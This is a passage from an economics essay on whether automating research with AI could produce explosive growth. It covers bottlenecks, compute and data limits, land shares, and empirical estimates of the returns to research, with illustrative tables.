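*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to bottlenecks, which economists take more seriously than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human. The task model supports this, because if machines do every task, doubling their number doubles the work on each one and so doubles research, whatever the value of σ.

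The two sides therefore disagree mainly about timing. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, arguing that past rates of automation are a poor guide because AI models now learn skills that transfer across many tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks, such as deciding which hypothesis to test. To show how long the last tasks can take, he cites self-driving cars, which have been in development for more than 20 years since an American race for them in 2005.

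New kinds of work would not necessarily keep people essential. Trammell and Korinek argue that humans have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that match all of them could also do any task invented later. They add that full automation does not require robots to keep getting cheaper, because if robots that can do everything can be built at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build them.

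People may keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them, as in childcare, sport or religious services. Trammell and Korinek cite this possibility from Korinek's other work. Such jobs could limit measured output if customers accept no substitute. They would not slow research directly, because research results don't have to come from a person.

Machines could also remain too scarce to do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if total computing power has a ceiling, people may keep the tasks that would take machines a lot of computing power. The paper builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of work on that task, or the value of one more unit of that work, also grows without limit. This definition also applies to inputs other than human work.

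### Experiments and computing power

AI companies use much of their computing power to test ideas for better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that if cleverer AI researchers cannot make do with fewer or smaller tests, a shortage of computing power could slow them down. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on thinking and half on experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. Unlimited free thinking would only double its research output. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by 35%.

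This matters most for an explosion in software alone, where the number of chips is fixed or grows independently of software progress. If thinking is unlimited but computing power for experiments grows by 40% a year, research also grows by 40% a year. That is enough for double-exponential growth if β = 0, but with the ratio λ/β = 1.5 used earlier for software, progress settles at 60% a year instead of exploding.

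Factories can make more chips, so computing power is not a permanent limit like a fixed number of people. If better technology raises output and a constant share of output pays for experiments, research again rises in proportion to technology. At β = 0, the finite-time explosion then returns, but it depends on how fast the economy can build chips and power stations rather than how fast software can improve. Training new models also takes computing power, but Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could work around some bottlenecks by repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training.

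Some experiments need time more than equipment, and extra machines help them only as far as researchers can work in parallel.

### Knowledge from real economic activity

Research also depends on information from making and using things. A factory learns which parts fail by running the production line, and a drug company learns about rare side effects by treating many patients. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this information may be a gross complement to research, in which case even many brilliant AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

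AI itself may face a similar limit. Recent models improved quickly partly because developers found ways to train them on text and images already on the internet. Further progress may require collecting much of what people learn through their work. More computing power cannot fully replace such data, because the two are complements in training.

If useful information grows in proportion to output, it replaces the number of machines as the input that limits research. With a constant population and people still producing the goods, output rises with A, so

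g_A ∝ A^(λ−β).

This is the same equation as for machine research funded from output. The need for real-world experience can therefore keep computing power from getting far ahead of the economy, but it doesn't prevent a finite-time explosion when β = 0.

That conclusion assumes that the last million deliveries provide as much useful information as the first million. Much economic activity is repetitive, so useful information may grow more slowly than output. If it grows with the square root of output, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ/2) at β = 0, and the explosion takes twice as long. If it grows only with the logarithm of output, technology grows double-exponentially at λ = 1 and never becomes infinite. A shortage of new experience would then have the same effect as steep diminishing returns, even if research itself had none.

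### Natural resources

Land, energy and minerals could limit growth even if machines did all the work. Trammell and Korinek represent them as a single fixed factor, W, which they call land:

Y = A · F(K, L)^0.95 · W^0.05,

where A multiplies all output and F combines capital and labour. Land receives 5% of income, slightly more than natural resources do today. Once machines can replace people, F grows in step with capital. If capital in turn keeps pace with output, a growth rate g_A for technology gives

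g_Y = g_A + 0.95 · g_Y, so g_Y = g_A / 0.05 = 20 · g_A.

Before automation, capital receives about a third of income, and the same calculation gives g_Y = 1.5 · g_A. If technology improves by 1.33% a year, automating production therefore raises long-run growth from 2% to 27%. Growth settles at this constant rate because production still requires land; otherwise, it would rise without limit.

| Land's share of income | Long-run growth of output after full automation of production |
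|---|---|
| 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 1% | 133% |

The economy would approach these rates slowly. The next table uses the earlier economy with a saving rate of 21%.

| Years after full automation of production | Output growth without land | Output growth with a 5% land share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 23% | 14% |
| 200 | 97% | 23% |

These figures assume that technology improves at a constant rate. If machines also do the research, a 5% land share is usually too small to prevent a finite-time explosion. Growth explodes if λ/β is above the Cobb-Douglas threshold, which is 0.05 here, and even the economy-wide estimate of 1/3 is well above that. At β = 0, any positive λ is enough for an explosion.

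Land matters more when research has logarithmic returns. Without land, these returns do not prevent an explosion once machines do everything. With land, capital can grow without limit only if technology does. In the long run, the logarithm of capital then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of technology, and growth is double-exponential rather than infinite at a finite date. A small fixed factor can therefore make diminishing returns steep enough to prevent an explosion when they otherwise would not be.

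All of this assumes that machines can gradually make up for scarce land. If land and machines were gross complements, accumulating capital would eventually stop raising output, and land's share of income would rise towards 100%. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Resources' share of income is not clearly rising, rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface.

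If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would grow 5,000-fold, and so equal all that sunlight, after about 430 years at today's growth rate of 2%, or 32 years in an explosion with 27% growth. Aghion and colleagues note that machines cannot escape the laws of thermodynamics by becoming more intelligent. Computing speed has risen about 100-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient.

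The margin still leaves room for some of the explosive paths described earlier. With a feedback strength of ε = 0.5 or more, growth would pass 30% a year well before the economy used up the margin. With ε = 0.1, the economy would run out of sunlight long before growth reached 30%, unless output per unit of energy rose greatly.

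## What the evidence says about returns to research

Whether growth would ever approach such physical limits depends on λ and β. Economists have estimated the ratio of λ to β for the whole economy and for many industries. They know much less about either number alone, although the case for steep diminishing returns depends on λ, which describes how growth responds to research at a given moment.

### How much research it takes to sustain growth

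Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Romer's model implies that it is constant, but they found that it had fallen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort across the whole economy by dividing American investment in intellectual property, which includes research and software, by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. It has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.2% a year, while technology has grown roughly a third as fast.

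Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. Sustaining this rate now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. With steady growth, λ/β is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research, which gives the following comparison.

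| | American economy | Computer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in research effort | 23-fold since the 1930s | 18-fold since the early 1970s |
| Improvement over the same period | About 3-fold | More than 2-million-fold |
| λ/β | 1/3 | 5 |
| Research needed to maintain growth after each doubling | 8 times as much | 15% more |

Research productivity fell by a similar factor in both cases, but chips improved far more over the same period. To judge how quickly a field is running out of ideas, we therefore have to compare the fall in its research productivity with the progress it made during that time.

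If other industries contributed half of the progress in chips, the ratio for chips would be 2.5 instead of 5. It would fall below 1 only if they contributed more than four fifths.

### Separating λ from β

Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, so a century of it fits λ = 1 and β = 3 exactly as well as λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. To tell the two pairs apart, we would need to see how growth responds to a sudden change in research. Suppose research grows by 6% a year and technology by 2%. Then research suddenly doubles and continues to grow by 6% a year from the higher level.

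| Years after research doubles | Growth, λ = 1 and β = 3 | Growth, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 2.14% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.13% |
| 25 | 2.3% | 2.12% |

In both cases, technology is eventually 26% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. After 25 years, it is 21% ahead with the high values but only 3% ahead with the low ones.

Real economies have not provided such a clean experiment. Research has mostly grown gradually, and an extra 0.14 percentage points of growth would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Firms and governments also spend more on research when they expect it to pay off, so faster growth after a research boom would not prove that the boom caused it.

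### Are researchers becoming less able?

Even the ratio depends on how economists measure research effort. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because many more people went to college. If the additional graduates were less able on average, research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers.

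Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. As colleges expanded, pay became more unequal both among researchers and among other graduates, as expected if the newcomers were less able than earlier graduates. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, people who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are below average at it. From these and other earnings figures, they estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

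They calculate that correcting for this decline makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times higher, which raises a ratio of 1/3 to about 3/5, the figure used earlier. The correction is smaller if the uncorrected measure of research grew faster. A 49% fall over 57 years takes about 1.2 percentage points a year off the growth of research. If measured research grew by 2.6% a year, this multiplies the ratio by 1.85. If it grew by 4.2% a year, the average rate since the 1930s, the ratio is multiplied by only 1.4, to a little under 1/2.

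The estimate also assumes that all the increase in pay inequality within these groups came from a changing mix of abilities. If employers instead began to pay more for the same differences in ability, ability fell by less than estimated. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge the assumption but point out that other changes may have reduced inequality and hidden part of the decline in ability.

Test scores support the direction of the result. An appendix to a later version, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026), compares Americans from two long-running surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more varied aptitude test scores, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. A study by Ufuk Akcigit and co-authors found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the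 country expanded its doctoral programmes.

Patent records are more ambiguous. Ekerdt and Wu find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s received over 40% fewer citations to their early patents than inventors who started in the 1980s, after controlling for the year, the field and the number of co-inventors. Lower ability would explain this, but so would a growing body of knowledge that each newcomer has to learn. The second explanation is a form of ideas getting harder to find, so it should be counted in β.

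The correction for ability does not separate λ from β. The 2024 version sets λ to 1, and the appendix shows that when λ can take other values, long-run growth depends only on their ratio. But studies that count researchers can underestimate λ if average ability falls as the number of researchers grows. Doubling the number of researchers would then less than double progress, even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work. This part of the apparent crowding would disappear if the additional researchers were copies of the same AI model.

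### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer the difficulty of finding ideas from the growth that follows. If regulation or weak competition slows growth, their measure of research productivity falls even if researchers are as inventive as ever. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) add in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that one can always make the equation fit by choosing a different β for each industry or period, although β is supposed to be constant.

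They therefore examined the two steps separately, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They matched American patents from 1977 to 2021 with census records of private firms. In these data, inflation-adjusted research spending tripled while sales per worker kept growing at roughly the same rate, the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues describe. But patents, citations and "breakthrough" patents all rose per dollar of research. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

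Earlier researchers had reported that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues find a similar decline when they look only at publicly listed companies, which many previous studies used. Those companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%, so data limited to them missed a growing part of invention.

The second step also held within firms. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken over time. However, the growth that was common to all firms and not explained by their own patents declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

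These results are evidence against a high β, but they do not imply that β is zero. Patents are a flow of new ideas, whereas g_A is that flow divided by the stock of existing ideas. If the stock quadruples while patents per researcher double, growth per researcher halves, which gives β = 1/2 when λ = 1. In Romer's model, where β = 0, patents per researcher would have quadrupled along with the stock.

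A β of 1/2 would put λ/β at 2, high enough for an explosion if research alone were automated and output kept pace with ideas. But machine researchers cost money, and patents can fund more of them only if those patents raise output. The lower ratio based on growth is the better guide to the feedback between research and output if the link from ideas to economy-wide growth has weakened permanently, but it is too low if the weakening is temporary.

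Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and the inventions that matter most for growth may not be the ones they patent. Fort and colleagues account for changes in patent office practice that affect every firm equally, but a firm could still learn to get more patents from the same research.

### Can the data support second-wave models?

Bloom and colleagues' evidence from individual products contradicts the original second-wave models. It does not contradict the version by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, in which new products replace exhausted ones, because a study that follows one product for decades would find falling research productivity whether or not this version is right.

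The patent data show signs of such turnover. Fort and colleagues report that between the 1970s and the 2010s, manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, while the share belonging to information, management and professional services rose to 66%. Inventors may have moved to new fields as opportunities in old ones dwindled. But this could also happen in Jones's model, with each new field taking more research to open up than the last.

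The second-wave explanation makes a more specific prediction, that research per product stays roughly constant as the population grows. Christopher Laincz and Pietro Peretto found in 2006 that the number of American firms had grown in step with the population, and that the number of research workers per firm had been roughly stable. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues add that the distribution of employment across American workplaces has also been roughly stable.

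This is hard to reconcile with the tripling that Ekerdt and Wu report in the share of workers who do research. If the number of firms grows in proportion to the population, tripling that share triples the number of researchers per firm. With λ = 0.5, growth should then have risen from 2% to about 3.5%. A fall in researchers' average ability could explain much of the discrepancy. If average ability halved, effective research per firm rose only 1.5-fold, and growth should have risen to about 2.5%, which would be much harder to detect. Different definitions of a research worker may explain some of the rest.

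The number of firms is also only a rough proxy for the number of products, since one company can sell thousands of products and a thousand restaurants may sell nearly the same one. If the number of products grew faster than the number of firms, research per product could have stayed constant even though research per firm rose.

Perfectly constant research per firm would be the best evidence for the second-wave account of the past, but it would be compatible with semi-endogenous growth too. In a semi-endogenous economy, the number of firms can grow with population for ordinary reasons, such as a fixed amount of labour needed to start a business, while ideas get harder to find. Constant research per firm would also leave λ unknown, because data in which research per product never changed cannot show what would happen if it rose a hundredfold.

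In 2007, Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt proposed a different test, comparing productivity growth with the growth of research and with the share of output spent on research. They argued that the growth of research had slowed without a matching slowdown in productivity growth, which contradicted semi-endogenous theory, and that the share of output spent on research had been fairly stable, which fitted second-wave theory.

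How strongly such a test counts against semi-endogenous theory depends on λ and β individually. Suppose the growth of research falls from 6% to 3% a year in an economy with λ/β = 1/3. Technology growth must eventually fall from 2% to 1%. After 30 years, it is down to about 1.3% if λ = 1 and β = 3, but only to about 1.8% if λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. The test can therefore count against a semi-endogenous model with high values of λ and β, but it has little power against one with low values.

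### Direct evidence on λ

To estimate λ alone, researchers need to compare different amounts of research at the same level of technology. Data on individual firms come closer to this than economy-wide trends do. Fort and colleagues estimate how a firm's patents change when it spends more on research, after removing changes that affect all firms in the same period. A 1% increase in research spending went with 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more in the 2010s. At those rates, doubling its research spending would have given a firm about 20% more patents in the earlier period and 39% more in the later one.

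This is the most direct evidence here on λ, but it does not measure λ for the whole economy. Fort and colleagues do not present their estimates as causal. A firm may spend more because it has discovered a promising opportunity, which would make the return look too high, while errors in measuring research spending would usually make it look too low. When all firms expand their research at once, they may also duplicate one another's work or benefit from one another's discoveries.

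Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues use a similar number, λ = 0.5, for improvements to a single product. They took it from earlier work by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors rather than estimating it. We can't tell from either number whether returns continue to follow a power of research when research increases a hundredfold.

The next table compares three functions, each with a local return of 0.5 when the research input is 1. The logarithmic function is 2% · (1 + 0.5 · ln R), and the last column uses the laboratory with a 4% ceiling.

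| Research input | Power, λ = 0.5 | Logarithm | Ceiling of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 6.6% | 3.96% |

The three functions give such similar results when research doubles that even unusually good data would barely distinguish them. They diverge only after increases in research far larger than most firms ever make. Yet if machines did the research but no other work, and ideas did not get harder to find, only the power function would produce a finite-time explosion.

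Changes in the local return provide some further evidence. If research on each product tripled, the local return would stay at 0.5 with the power function but fall to 0.32 with the logarithm and 0.25 with the ceiling. Fort and colleagues found that the return rose while total research tripled, whereas with steep diminishing returns it would fall for a firm moving along a fixed curve. Jerry Hausman and co-authors had earlier found that the return fell between 1968 and 1974, but their sample had only 128 firms.

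I consider this only mild evidence against steeply diminishing returns. The additional research may have gone into more products, leaving research per product far from any ceiling, and firms may have changed what they patent. The number of patents on different products could also keep growing even if there were a ceiling on improvements to each one. The data therefore don't rule out the steeply diminishing returns that second-wave models need in order to avoid predicting enormous gains from having fewer products.

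### Returns in AI research

AI software has improved unusually quickly. Trammell and Korinek report a 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The estimate draws on studies of language models, computer vision and other fields. The number of AI researchers has grown more slowly than software efficiency, so the implied λ/β is above 1, as are the later estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 already mentioned.

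These estimates have the same identification problem as those for the whole economy, and they also depend on what counts as research input. AI researchers use large amounts of computing power for experiments, and its supply has grown faster than the number of researchers. The table uses illustrative growth rates for the inputs to show how much the choice of input could matter if efficiency doubles every year.

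| Research input | Assumed growth of input | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 30% a year | 2.6 |
| People and computing power, equal weights | 30% a year and threefold a year | 1.0 |
| Computing power only | Threefold a year | 0.6 |

If past progress came largely from growth in experiments, the ratio is lower than a count of researchers suggests. To predict what happens when AI supplies unlimited thinking, we also need the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. We cannot infer it from trends in the two inputs, because both grew at the same time.

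Outside AI, some economists suspect that people and equipment are complements in research. Fort and colleagues mention work by Jakub Growiec and co-authors and by Lorenz Ekerdt, in which a shortage of research equipment makes ideas look harder to find. Part of the measured β would then reflect this shortage, which investment could fix. But the same complementarity would limit what AI researchers could achieve without more laboratories and computers.

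Evidence about what AI can do in research bears on different parameters. According to Trammell and Korinek, Tyna Eloundou and co-authors found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models of 11 job groups. Exposure roughly indicates the share of research tasks that machines might do or assist with, but not whether people would still be needed for the remaining tasks or how well those tasks substitute for one another.

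Tania Babina and co-authors found that AI has contributed to firms' growth mainly by speeding up product innovation. If firms are adding new products, AI is so far helping to spread research over more products, as second-wave models assume. If they are improving existing products, AI is increasing the research on each one. These two cases have different effects on long-run growth, even if firms' sales rise equally.

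Tests of AI models against human experts measure how much research one machine can do. A model that matches ten experts or needs fewer experiments to reach the same answer raises R, but neither result measures λ or β. To measure λ, an experimenter could give the same problem and the same equipment per copy to one, ten and a thousand copies of a model, and compare their progress over the same period. This comparison isn't possible with human teams, because people differ in ability and cannot forget what they learned in an earlier trial. To measure β, the experimenter could keep the number of copies fixed and track how their progress slows as the easier improvements run out.
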